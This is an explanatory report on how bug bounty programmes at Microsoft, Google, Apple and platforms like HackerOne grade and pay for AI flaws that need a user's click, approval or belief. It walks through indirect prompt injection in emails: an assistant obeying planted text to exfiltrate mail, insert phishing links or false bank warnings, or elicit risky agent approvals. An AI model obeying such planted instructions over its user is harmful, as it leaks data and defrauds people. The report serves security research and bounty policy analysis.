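# Bug bounties for AI security flaws that need a human action

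## How bug bounties work and why a required human action matters

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for reports of security flaws that meet its rules. Companies run bounties because outsiders find flaws that their own staff miss, and because a researcher with a lawful buyer has less reason to sell a flaw to an attacker or publish it before a fix exists. Apple (2025) reported paying more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020. Apple, Google and Microsoft receive reports directly. Other companies hire a platform such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti, which hosts the programme and often does the first review.

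Bounty rules developed around flaws in ordinary code, and they do not fit one kind of attack on AI products well. The attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, the system follows the text, and the harm depends on what a person does next. The person may click a link, believe a false summary or approve a request from an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or running commands, on a user's behalf). A vendor has reason to pay for the report if it thinks the flaw is that the AI system followed an attacker's instructions, but it may pay less or nothing if it thinks the user made a mistake.

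### From submission to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written email makes Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose the contents of another email. She reports the flaw through Microsoft's online portal, including the steps to reproduce it, what an attacker could gain and the identifier of the Copilot conversation. The report then goes through triage, the first review, in which the vendor decides whether it is valid, how severe it is and who will handle it. Microsoft does this in two steps. It first checks the report, usually within two US business days, and either closes it or assigns it a case number and a case manager. Engineers then try to reproduce the flaw, which takes from a few days to two weeks, and rate its severity, which usually determines the reward.

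Microsoft uses a published severity table to grade AI flaws as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical. It sends Important and Critical cases to the product team for repair. It takes no further action on Low or Moderate cases, or on cases where it concludes that the product is working as designed.

A separate team decides how much to pay. For a flaw that discloses information, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists $12,000 at Critical, $6,000 at Important, $2,000 at Moderate and nothing at Low, with a tenth of those amounts for an incomplete report. If a required click lowers the grade by even one step, the researcher loses at least half of the award. Copilot has paid for Moderate flaws since February 2025, yet under Microsoft's general guide a Moderate case closes without a fix. Either Microsoft sometimes pays for flaws that it does not send for repair, or the guide has not been updated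 to match the programme.

A researcher who disagrees with a company's decision has little recourse. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, with terms dated November 2026, leave every award to the company's sole discretion and allow one re-review if the researcher requests it within 30 days. Apple gives researchers three weeks to request a reassessment, and in most cases won't consider information received after it resolves the issue. Apple also complains that it receives many unchecked AI-written reports, which slow its handling of real ones. At Google, a panel votes on the reward. Google's *Frequently asked questions* warn researchers not to infer much from the priority a report receives at triage, since a top-priority report may earn nothing and a low-priority one may earn a substantial sum.

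Platforms follow a similar process. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* lists two to four business days for validation, another four to ten days for the customer's review, and payment about two weeks after submission. The award depends on severity, impact and the quality of the report. A researcher who cannot settle a dispute with the programme can ask HackerOne to mediate.

### What the closing labels mean

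An accurate report can still earn no bounty. The label on the closed report is often the only public indication of why, and vendors use these labels differently.

On HackerOne, the label also affects the researcher's reputation, a points score that carries over between programmes. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, Resolved adds seven points, Not Applicable subtracts five and Spam subtracts ten. Duplicate can raise or lower the score, depending on the outcome of the original report. Informative, which leaves the score unchanged, is for reports that contain valid information but require no action. Programmes use it both for findings outside their scope and for risks they have decided to accept.

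Google's nearest equivalent is Won't Fix, which it uses when the product is working as intended, the impact is too small to matter, or Google had already found the issue itself. Bugcrowd once used the same name but replaced it with Informational. Bugcrowd's *The Informational Revolution* explains that "won't fix" implied that something was broken and the customer was refusing to fix it, which could cause legal or compliance trouble when the feature was working as designed. Informational counts as an accepted outcome, and Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* reserves it for findings that staff can reproduce but the customer will not fix, for instance because another safeguard already covers them.

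Intigriti, unlike the others, clearly separates real vulnerabilities that a company chooses not to fix from reports that show no distinct, exploitable vulnerability. Its *Submission states & close reasons* calls the first Accepted Risk and credits the researcher with a valid finding. It calls the second Informative if the report still contains something useful, and tells programmes not to use that label as a "kind rejection". Microsoft's label Complete carries the least information, since it covers both flaws that Microsoft has fixed and flaws that it has decided not to fix.

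A status of "Informative" or "Won't Fix" on a report about an AI product is weak evidence that the attack failed, because the vendor may simply have accepted the risk. Outsiders often cannot find out which happened. HackerOne requires the programme's approval before a researcher publishes any closed report, including those marked Informative, and Google's own site includes only reports that ended in a fix.

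### Two rules that share a name

Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing something harmful. Bounty rules use the phrase for two different things, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what a programme excludes.

One rule of conduct forbids researchers to deceive real people while they test. Microsoft's Copilot programme binds researchers to the company's rules for security testing, which prohibit phishing (fraudulent messages that pose as trustworthy ones) and other social engineering against Microsoft employees. The rules also forbid researchers to use Microsoft's services for such attacks on anyone else. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* similarly protect its employees and users. A researcher can still report a flaw that works by deception. She can set up a test account, as Microsoft asks, send the hostile email to herself and play the victim.

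The other is an eligibility rule under which the programme will not pay for a flaw if exploiting it depends on deceiving someone or on the victim doing something improbable. Microsoft's Copilot page lists findings "requiring extensive or unlikely user actions" among those that typically earn nothing. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings*, a default list for programmes on the platform, also treats "theoretical vulnerabilities that require unlikely user interaction" as invalid, except in rare cases with clear security impact. GitHub applies the rule to deception. It is aware that look-alike and invisible characters can be used to show misleading text to other users, but it classes such reports as low-risk and ineligible.

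A rule against attacks that need "unlikely" or "extensive" user actions does not, as worded, exclude an attack that needs one routine click. An exclusion without such a qualifier is harder to interpret. The *Bug Bounty Program* of Honeycomb, a company that sells software-monitoring tools, lists "Social engineering" as out of scope without explanation. This could mean that researchers may not phish Honeycomb's staff, or that Honeycomb won't pay for any flaw that involves deceiving a user. A triager who takes the broader reading can reject a report under wording that the drafter may have meant only as a rule for researchers' conduct.

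Microsoft's general guidelines use the term "social engineering" more narrowly. They deny awards for submissions that require social engineering of the company's support desk, employees or contractors, which leaves open whether a submission that requires deceiving a customer could qualify. The guidelines also use the term for researchers' attempts to trick the bounty team into paying.

### One email, four endings

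Prompt injection is text from an attacker that an AI system treats as instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the system handles for its user, such as an email or a web page.

Suppose a stranger emails someone an invitation to a village fair that includes a line asking any AI assistant to end its summary with a recipe for leek soup. The recipient asks her assistant to summarise her email. The language model receives her request and the emails together as a single text, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish her instructions from the stranger's. It adds the recipe to the summary. This does no harm, but the stranger has influenced what someone else's assistant does.

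A hostile sender would want something other than soup. From the same beginning, the attack can end in four ways:

- *Unasked sending.* The assistant itself sends the user's data to the attacker, which security researchers call exfiltration. She has done nothing except ask for a summary. This is a zero-click attack, one that needs no action by the victim.
- *The click.* The summary contains a link, and the data leaves only if she clicks it. This is a one-click attack.
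- *The belief.* The summary contains a false warning, perhaps that her bank has locked her account and she must ring a certain number. The assistant sends nothing anywhere. She loses money only if she believes the warning and acts on it.
- *The approval.* The assistant is an agent, and it proposes an action that the attacker wants. An approval prompt appears, a dialog in which the agent asks the user to permit the action, and she permits it.

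When the assistant sends data without being asked, the attack is plainly a technical compromise, meaning it breaks a system's security without having to deceive a person. An attack that relies on the user believing a lie looks most like ordinary phishing, except that the lie comes from her own assistant instead of a stranger's email. When the attack needs her to click a link, much depends on how much the assistant has already done. If it has put her private data into the link, her click only completes a leak that was well under way. Attacks that need her approval are complicated because the vendor added the approval prompt as a safeguard, so the consent the attacker needs is also the defence the vendor relies on.

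### How conventional scoring treats the user's part

Flaws that need a human action were a problem in ordinary software long before AI assistants, and security professionals usually rate them as less severe. The most widely used scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, owns and maintains it. Vendors need not base their bounties on CVSS, and Microsoft's four grades are a separate scale, but CVSS shows how much the profession has thought a required click should lower a flaw's severity.

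In version 3.1 of CVSS, the basic score adds a figure for impact to a figure for exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. Exploitability is a product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The last factor is 0.85 if the attacker can act alone and 0.62 if another person must take part. The worst case within a single system is a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network, easily and without an account, causing a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its impact figure is 5.87. Its exploitability is 3.89 without user interaction and 2.84 with it, so the totals are 9.76 and 8.71, which round up to 9.8 and 8.8. Scores from 9.0 count as Critical and those from 7.0 to 8.9 as High, so the required action lowers the flaw's rating from Critical to High.

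It does not always do so. The same formula gives these results for three easy network attacks:

| What the attacker achieves | No user interaction | User interaction required |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in one system | 9.8 (Critical) | 8.8 (High) |
| The same, where the flaw also reaches resources under a different security authority | 10.0 (Critical) | 9.6 (Critical) |
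| Total loss of confidentiality only | 7.5 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |

The flaw in the last row is the most similar to an assistant that leaks a user's mail. The scoring system covers all three flaws even though each requires a person to act. FIRST's scoring guidance discusses "vulnerabilities requiring social engineering" as a normal category and includes a malicious PDF among its examples.

Version 3.1 crudely applies the same discount to a single natural click as to a long and improbable series of steps. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, partly corrects this with three values. The value None means the same as before. Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction, such as using a website that an attacker has tampered with. Active covers specific, conscious acts, as well as acts by which users undermine their own protection. Its examples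 include accepting or dismissing a prompt or security warning.

That example shows that the approval ending counts as Active. The click probably does too, since the user deliberately acts on something the attacker supplied. The value for unasked sending, despite its zero-click label, depends on when the assistant processes the mail. If it does so as mail arrives, the value is None. If the attack runs only when the user asks for a summary, her request looks like Passive interaction, and a strict scorer using version 3.1 could apply the full discount for it. The belief ending fits the metric worst. The metric concerns a person's part in compromising the vulnerable system, and a user who phones a fraudster has arguably compromised nothing in the assistant, because her loss happens elsewhere.

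### What a click is worth to Apple

Apple pays up to $2 million for an attack that starts from only a phone number or email address and takes control of a device's kernel, the core of its operating system, with no user interaction. If the user has to do something, the maximum is $1 million. Before November 2025 the maximums were $1 million and $250,000, so a required user action used to reduce the top award by three-quarters and now reduces it by half. Apple says it wants rewards to reflect the attacks it sees in the real world, above all commercial spyware, for which one-click attacks through the browser remain a critical way in.

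These are maximum payments for rare and very expensive work, and a researcher must submit the full chain of exploits to earn them. They also apply to attacks in which the user's action lets the attacker in and technical flaws do the rest, so they are a better guide to the click ending than to the belief ending. Apple's discount for a required user action also varies. For a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the check that macOS runs on downloaded apps, Apple pays $100,000 if the victim only has to open the app in the usual way. If the bypass needs a little more from the victim, even a routine step such as dragging the app into the Applications folder, Apple pays at most $10,000.

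## How Microsoft lowers severity when a user must click

Microsoft also pays less for flaws that need a victim's help, but less directly than Apple does. A required click lowers the flaw's severity, which determines the reward, though the reward tables for Copilot do not mention clicks.

### Three rows for prompt injection

The severity table that Microsoft uses for AI flaws is the *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which its staff call the AI "bug bar". Prompt injection comes under inference manipulation, a category for flaws that let an attacker change a model's response to an individual request without changing the model itself. The table has three rows for it:

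| What the attacker can do | What the user must do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
| The same | Something ("one or more clicks") | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Not specified | No grade: "Content-related issue" |

The first two rows describe the same harm, so their severity differs only because of what the user must do. The second row doesn't limit the number of clicks, so an attack that needs five is rated Important, the same as an attack that needs one. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which allows a triager to depart from the table, but it doesn't publish a scale for that adjustment.

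The third row says "content-related issue" instead of giving a grade. Microsoft assesses these issues separately under its responsible AI principles, and its Copilot programmes normally pay nothing for them. Researchers can still report them through the security portal by selecting "AI derived harm" as the impact. Misleading answers belong in this row. For example, if a hostile email puts a false bank warning into a summary, the attacker has manipulated the output, but Copilot has not leaked the user's data or acted on her behalf. The report would normally earn nothing, even if the warning could cost her a lot of money.

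The table does not define user interaction, and under CVSS it is unclear whether the victim's own request for a summary counts. Microsoft seems not to count it. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarise a web page. If the answer contains an image that her browser fetches from the attacker's server, the data leaves "without any user interaction". If the answer contains a link to that server instead, the data leaves only when she clicks. Microsoft rates the first attack Critical and the second Important, even though the injected text may be nearly identical and the stolen data may be the same.

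Attacks that obtain a user's approval are harder to rate. Where Microsoft cannot otherwise block a harmful result, it relies on the user's explicit consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user must approve the text and send it herself. An approval is a click, so by the table's wording an attack that obtains one should be rated Important. Microsoft could also argue that the safeguard left the decision to the user and she made it, and it has rejected a report on approval dialogs.

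### What one email was worth in early 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the version of the assistant for work and school accounts. Microsoft ran a bounty programme for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026 as part of Zero Day Quest, a live hacking event. Only participants in the event could earn the awards, which were for Critical and Important flaws.

Suppose a participant sent a hostile email to her own test account and then asked Copilot to summarise her inbox. With a high-quality report, her award for inference manipulation would have depended on what happened next:

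| Result | Severity | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot leaks her mail with no further action | Critical | $8,000 |
| Her mail leaks when she clicks a link | Important | $4,000 |
| Her mail leaks when she clicks, but Microsoft lowers the grade because the attack is hard to carry out | Moderate | $0 |
| Copilot shows her a false warning | Content-related issue | $0 |
| Her mail leaks only after "extensive or unlikely user actions" | Any | Normally $0 |

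The AI classification has no Moderate row for prompt injection. A report could still be rated Moderate if Microsoft adjusted the grade for ease of exploitation or applied its separate classification for online services, which the programme also used. The second step down took $4,000 off the award, the same as the first.

The payment also depended on the quality of the report. Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* defines a high-quality report as one with a reliable, minimal demonstration and a detailed, correct analysis of the flaw. (MSRC is the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports.) A low-quality report earned $2,000 for a Critical flaw and $1,250 for an Important one. A high-quality report of a one-click attack earned twice as much as a low-quality report of a zero-click attack.

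### "Extensive or unlikely"

None of Microsoft's Copilot rules define "extensive or unlikely user actions". The phrase also appears in the programme for Microsoft's ordinary online services, in a list of flaws that depend on how users configure or use a product.

This exclusion probably does not cover every click, for two reasons. First, if it did, hardly any flaw in the classification's second row could earn a bounty, yet the programmes offer money for Important flaws. Second, Microsoft has written a blanket exclusion when it wanted one. At its 2025 live event, it set special challenges for SharePoint and Exchange, its document-sharing and email services, and excluded "vulnerabilities requiring user interaction or significant preconditions". The Copilot challenge at the same event, which offered $50,000 for reaching another user's conversation history, had no such line and kept the Copilot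 programme's usual exclusions.

There is a lot of room for disagreement between one click and "extensive". For example, in a post on attempts to plant instructions in an assistant's memory, Microsoft (2026) describes a link that opens the assistant with the attacker's prompt already filled in, and calls this "a practical 1-click attack vector". It lists separately, as social engineering, the case in which an attacker tricks the user into pasting the prompt herself. The assistant may receive the same prompt either way. If that prompt would make the assistant leak her data, the link version easily fits the Important row. A triager could exclude the pasting version because copying and pasting a stranger's text takes several deliberate steps, or could accept it because people often paste prompts they find online.

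"Unlikely" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a click by one particular recipient or by anyone the attacker contacts. If one recipient in fifty clicks a certain link, a click by any single recipient is improbable. But if the attacker writes to 200 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A triager who considers one victim and a researcher who considers a mailing list could therefore both apply the rule honestly and reach opposite answers.

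If a flaw requires a user to click, Microsoft can lower its severity grade, and the bounty team can also rule the report ineligible under the exclusion, which removes the rest of the award. Microsoft reviews submissions case by case but reserves the right to reject any that it judges to fall under an exclusion, even if the flaw is otherwise eligible.

### A bonus for zero-click attacks

Microsoft widened the gap at the 2025 live event, which was open by invitation from 3 March to 3 April. It added 100% to the award for prompt injection that exfiltrates a user's data "without any user interaction", and 50% to awards for Copilot flaws outside the listed bonus categories. This made the ratio of the first award to the second a third larger, whatever the base amounts were.

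Microsoft's Copilot rules of late November 2024 offered base awards of up to $30,000 for Critical inference manipulation and $12,000 for Important. If those figures still applied in March, a report of a zero-click theft could earn $60,000 and a report of a one-click theft $18,000.

A researcher with a one-click attack might still have been able to claim the full 100% bonus under another category in the same list, which covered unauthorised leaks of sensitive data, such as emails and chats, between identities. That category's description did not mention user interaction, but it is unclear from the published terms whether Microsoft would have accepted a one-click prompt injection there.

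### Why Microsoft wrote the classification, and how it changed

Microsoft published the classification in August 2023, two months before it opened its first bounty for AI products. According to *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the aim was to give outside researchers and the company's engineers a common framework for discussing the impact of a report. Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, gave a similar reason in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024). He said that any bounty first needs a clear definition of what counts as a bug, and shared terms for what a flaw is, what it affects and how severe it is.

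Paverd's main test was whether a flaw harmed other people. Microsoft would act at once on a prompt injection that harmed other users, while one that made the AI "perhaps behave slightly differently" might not meet the bar. He was most interested in attacks that send private data to the attacker. The podcast's host, Sherrod DeGrippo, who also works at Microsoft, spoke more directly to the problem of clicks, describing an AI flaw as something that "involves the user and what the user does with it". Neither explained why requiring a click should lower a flaw's severity.

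The 2023 announcement also doesn't explain why a required click lowers severity, and the severity test it describes doesn't consider clicks. At the time, Microsoft called the main category "command injection" and graded it by who was affected. A manipulated response that only the attacker saw was out of scope. Microsoft assigned higher severity if the response was "directly shown to other users" or used in decisions that affected them.

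Under that wording, a false bank warning in someone else's summary looks like a fairly serious flaw, because the attacker has manipulated a response that another person reads. By July 2025 Microsoft was using a narrower test. It wrote that influencing a model's output often has no security impact on the user, and that it considers an injection a vulnerability when there is such an impact, such as data exfiltration or unintended actions. The change gave researchers a clearer rule for data theft, but attacks that work by misleading the user no longer appear to count as vulnerabilities.

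### From higher prices to the rules of late 2026

In February 2025, Microsoft decided to pay up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. Its announcement, *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, said that even moderate flaws can have significant implications for security and reliability. It also added the classification for online services to the grading rules. Researchers who study prompt injection stood to gain less. By May 2026, Microsoft offered $5,000 at Moderate severity only for two kinds of conventional code flaw, and at most $1,000 for inference manipulation.

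The larger awards for prompt injection had also shrunk by then. For high-quality reports of inference manipulation, the consumer programme offered:

| Severity | Late November 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $30,000 | $8,000 |
| Important | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Moderate | $0 | $1,000 |

Dropping from Critical to Important reduced a researcher's award by 60% under the older table and 50% under the newer one. The reduction became smaller only because Microsoft cut the zero-click award by more (73%) than the one-click award (67%). Microsoft's revision history lists an update to the award table on 16 May 2025 but doesn't describe the changes, so the cuts may date from then.

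On 20 October 2026, Microsoft (2026) replaced its levels of report quality with two, Complete and Not Complete. A Complete report must state the conditions of the attack, including any prerequisites and anything needed to trigger the flaw. Microsoft judges completeness on the initial submission, so the researcher must describe there what the user has to do. Microsoft still assesses severity separately.

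For information disclosure, the consumer Copilot programme now pays only a tenth of the full award if a report is missing an element and is therefore Not Complete. It pays half if the need for a click lowers the grade from Critical to Important. The programme still excludes flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions".

The award can also depend on the flaw's category. An injection that leaks data might count as both information disclosure and inference manipulation, and Microsoft pays only the highest award each submission qualifies for. Under the May 2026 rules, a high-quality report of a one-click leak could earn $6,000 as information disclosure, three-quarters of what a zero-click attack earned as inference manipulation.

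Microsoft 365 Copilot, the subject of the worked example, is less certain to be covered by a bounty now that the live event is over. Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program*, revised on 22 October 2026, lists Outlook, Teams and SharePoint but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it pays nothing for Moderate flaws. A Copilot flaw may still be eligible, because Microsoft (2025) brought all of its online services into scope by default in December 2025 and made critical vulnerabilities in them eligible even where no programme exists. A zero-click theft of a company's email through Copilot should qualify on that basis. The one-click version is rated only Important, so the researcher may receive nothing because of the click, unless Microsoft treats it as a flaw in a listed service such as Outlook.

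## The rules of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft grades the severity of data theft by whether the user had to click. Google and OpenAI sort reports mainly by what the attacker changed or stole and, in some categories, by whether the user agreed to it. Under rules like these, a click can leave the researcher's reward unchanged or disqualify the report, depending on what the user understood when she clicked.

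### Injections the victim cannot see

Google published its first criteria for AI flaws on 26 October 2023. The criteria drew on exercises by its AI red team, staff who attack Google's systems to find weaknesses (Google, 2023). They list attack scenarios and mark each as in or out of scope. Prompt injections are in scope if they are "invisible to victims" and change the state of the victim's account or assets.

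That wording does not mention clicks, so whether an attack that needs one qualifies depends on what has to be invisible. Suppose a hostile email makes an assistant delete calendar entries once the user presses an innocent-looking button. The user sees the button but does not know that an attack is under way. On the natural reading, a report of this attack qualifies, though a strict triager could argue that an attack with a visible button is not invisible.

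Because the scenario requires a changed account, it does not cover plain data theft. An assistant that copies a user's mail to an attacker leaves her mailbox as it was. A researcher would have to rely on a catch-all row, in which Google accepts any other AI flaw that clearly meets its usual tests for a security or abuse issue. Mail theft should easily meet those tests, since Google's general rules cover anything that substantially affects the confidentiality of user data.

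Reports of false warnings might have qualified under these criteria. Google excluded misleading content that a person generates "in your own session", but that doesn't cover a stranger who plants a false bank warning in someone else's summary. In another row, Google accepted injections into tools whose response is "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". It probably meant automated decisions, such as a filter's choice of which messages to block, but it didn't specify who must make the decision. A researcher could argue that a user who reads the warning and calls the number in it has made one.

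### Abuse risks

Google handled these reports in an abuse programme, separate from its main vulnerability programme. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. A vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so Google usually keeps the feature and adds protections against large-scale misuse.

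One example in the rules is a social app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use this feature to build a large database of targets. The remedy is a quota. The rules also cover methods of misuse but not single instances. A technique for getting large numbers of fake reviews past Google Maps' defences qualifies, but a report that one particular business has fake reviews does not.

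An assistant cannot summarise email without reading what strangers have written, so some risk comes with the feature. Classifying this as an abuse risk gives a vendor grounds to pay for a report even when the code has no errors. Google's impact test also suited attacks that work by deception, because it counted financial loss and the number of users at risk as well as privacy violations.

The reward depended on impact and probability together:

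| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as the victim's ID or access to her device, and how likely she was to notice the attack. For high-impact attacks, the maximum reward was 90% lower if the probability was low rather than high. The panel could also pay less for flaws that need "unusual user interaction". Clicking a link in a summary is hardly unusual, so under this wording the need for a click would not necessarily have reduced the researcher's reward.

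### What a downgrade costs

Google's main programme has a more explicit scale for how much the victim must do. Under its February 2025 rules, bugs requiring "exceedingly unlikely user interaction" typically earn no money. Google's example is a flaw that works only if the victim types attack code into Google Maps by hand and then double-clicks an error message. If an attack needs "significant user interaction", Google lowers the reward by one step. The rules list no reduction for less than significant interaction.

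Downgrades vary in size. A downgrade always reduces a $5,000 reward to $3,133.70, a cut of 37%. In one of the rules' worked examples, a downgrade for minor impact reduces $10,000 to $7,500, a cut of 25%. Both cuts are smaller than Microsoft's, which can halve a reward if the attack requires a click. But Google's panel can apply several downgrades to one report, and it has a separate one for flaws that Google considers unexploitable in practice. An attack that needs a lot of help from the victim might receive both.

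Google doesn't define "significant", just as Microsoft doesn't define "extensive", but the Maps example shows how far-fetched an attack must be before Google rejects it outright for user interaction. An attack that needs one click is much more plausible than that example.

### The AI programme of October 2025

Google announced a separate bounty programme for its AI products on 6 October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The new programme took over AI reports from the abuse programme. Google wanted to make the scope and reward amounts clearer, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. A report belongs in the new programme if interaction with a language model or other generative AI system is an integral part of the flaw (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

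Four of its categories bear on attacks that involve a user:

| Category | What the attacker must achieve | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Change a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leak sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plant lasting HTML code on a Google-branded site, where it reaches other users without a warning label | $5,000 |
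| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment without significant user interaction | $5,000 |

The two larger maximums are from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The figure for phishing enablement is from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, and the one for context manipulation is from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

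These amounts are for flagship products, which include Gemini, the AI features in Search, and core office applications such as Gmail. In a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, the base award for a rogue action is at most $15,000. The base award for data theft is at most $15,000 in both flagship and standard products. Google then adjusts the award for the quality of the report. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the multipliers match those in Google's other programmes, where an exceptional report earns one and a half times the base amount and a poor one earns half. An exceptional report of a rogue action in a flagship product can therefore earn up to $30,000, and a poor one up to $10,000.

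Google's description of rogue actions does not mention whether the user has to do anything. For data theft, Google asks whether the user approved the leak, which is a narrower question than whether she did anything. A user who clicks a link that carries her private mail agrees to visit a page, but nobody has asked her whether the page's owner may have her mail. If Google counts only consent to the leak as approval, a one-click theft can earn the same $15,000 as a zero-click theft. If it counts the click as approval, the report earns nothing in this category. The first reading is more plausible, because approving something normally involves knowing what it is.

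Context manipulation is the only one of the four with a threshold for interaction. It covers attacks with lasting effects, such as a false "memory" that an assistant keeps using in later conversations. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives the condition as "without significant user interaction". Asking for a summary should not count as significant, and a single click probably should not either. The interaction is arguably significant if the victim pastes in a long text from a stranger, confirms that the assistant should remember it and dismisses a warning.

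SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both report that the programme excludes prompt injections. Taken literally, this would rule out many of the attacks in its categories, since an injection in an email or a web page is an obvious way to make an assistant leak data or change an account. The exclusion makes sense if it applies to injections that only change what the model writes. On that reading, a researcher who can change the model's writing style would earn a reward only by showing that the same weakness has a further effect, such as letting a stranger delete a user's files, which would count as a rogue action.

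Google has since stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme after invalid, AI-generated submissions overwhelmed reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The freeze does not apply to Google's AI programme.

### How narrow phishing enablement is

Google's "phishing enablement" bounty category covers few of the AI flaws that help someone deceive a user. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker must inject HTML, the code of web pages, into a Google-branded site. The injected code must persist and reach other users. The page must lack a warning that it shows user-generated content, and Google must find the attack convincing.

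A false bank warning in an email summary fails at least one of these conditions, because the assistant writes the summary when the user asks for it and the warning does not stay on a Google page for later visitors. If the warning is plain text, the attacker has also injected no HTML. The warning would come much closer to qualifying if the attacker could place it as a formatted notice on a shared page that many people open.

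A persistent fake notice on a Google site reaches everyone who visits, and visitors have good reason to trust the address in their browser. It also has an obvious fix, such as blocking the code or labeling the page. But a user who reads a false warning in her assistant's summary also trusts it because of where it appears, and she can lose just as much money.

### Why Google does not pay for misleading content

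Google classes jailbreaks, false statements and similar faults as content-related issues. It wants them reported through the feedback buttons in its products, which also record the model and the context. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying it doesn't believe a bounty programme "is the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google says the programme exists to bring security vulnerabilities and abuse issues directly to the company and to reward researchers promptly.

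This explanation mostly restates the decision. A year earlier, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gave fuller reasons for Google's exclusion of jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its harm to users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible.

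The point about harm does not apply when a stranger's email misleads someone else's assistant, because the attacker and the victim are different people, and anyone can assess the loss of a victim who rings a fraudster. The other two points apply fairly well. An attacker can word a false bank warning in thousands of ways, and a triager would struggle to decide whether the second researcher to report one had found anything new. A vendor could deal with this by paying for each weakness rather than each wording, so that everyone who uses the same weakness to get a false statement into a summary has found the same flaw. Google already made a similar distinction in its abuse rules, between a technique for posting fake reviews and one business's fake reviews.

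Brown and Jaycox said that the team was still reassessing the scope and planned to give selected researchers grants to study excluded kinds of flaw, including jailbreaks. The grants were partly meant to help the team learn how to classify the impact of these flaws and recognise duplicates.

### Effective approval in Chrome

Google's browser, Chrome, has an agent that can click and type on websites for the user, and Chrome's own bounty programme covers flaws in it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) offered up to $20,000 for serious vulnerabilities that breach the agent's security boundaries. That amount may have changed, because *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google lowered Chrome's payouts in a spring 2026 overhaul.

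The Hacker News (2025) lists three results of an indirect prompt injection that qualify:

- The agent carries out a rogue action "without confirmation".
- The agent leaks sensitive data "without an effective opportunity for user approval".
- The attack gets past a safeguard that should have stopped it.

This wording on data theft is better than the AI programme's because its test is whether the user had a real chance to refuse. She has no such chance if a link secretly carries her mail, even though she clicks it, or if a dialog vanishes before she can read it. If Chrome shows her which data will go to which site and she agrees, she had an effective opportunity to refuse, and the report should fail.

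Whether an attack meets the condition on rogue actions depends on when Chrome asks for confirmation. According to Parker, Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens one. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and get permission or hand the step to the user. It may not always pause, because some of these checks rely on AI models, which can miss things. If an attacker gets the agent to pay without pausing, the payment is a rogue action without confirmation, and the attacker has probably bypassed a safeguard too. Neither is true if the user approved the payment, at least as the rule is written.

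An approval dialog can itself mislead the user, and Chrome's developers have dealt with a similar problem in ordinary browser windows. The *Chrome Security FAQ* of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats a deceptive display as a security bug if attackers are already using it to trick people, or if the researcher makes a convincing case that it would lead a user to make a wrong security decision or take another action with real security consequences. A permission request that appears to come from one site but comes from another meets that standard, while a trick that only gets someone to follow an unexpected link does not.

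The developers often judge such cases by what a "reasonable and prudent" user would do. This user is not a security expert but pays attention to on-screen warnings and labels. Bugs that depend on user error can still qualify, unless a prudent user would have seen through the deception. The Chromium project also welcomes reports of prompts that a user can accept without having a chance to decide, for example because the user was already holding down the Enter key.

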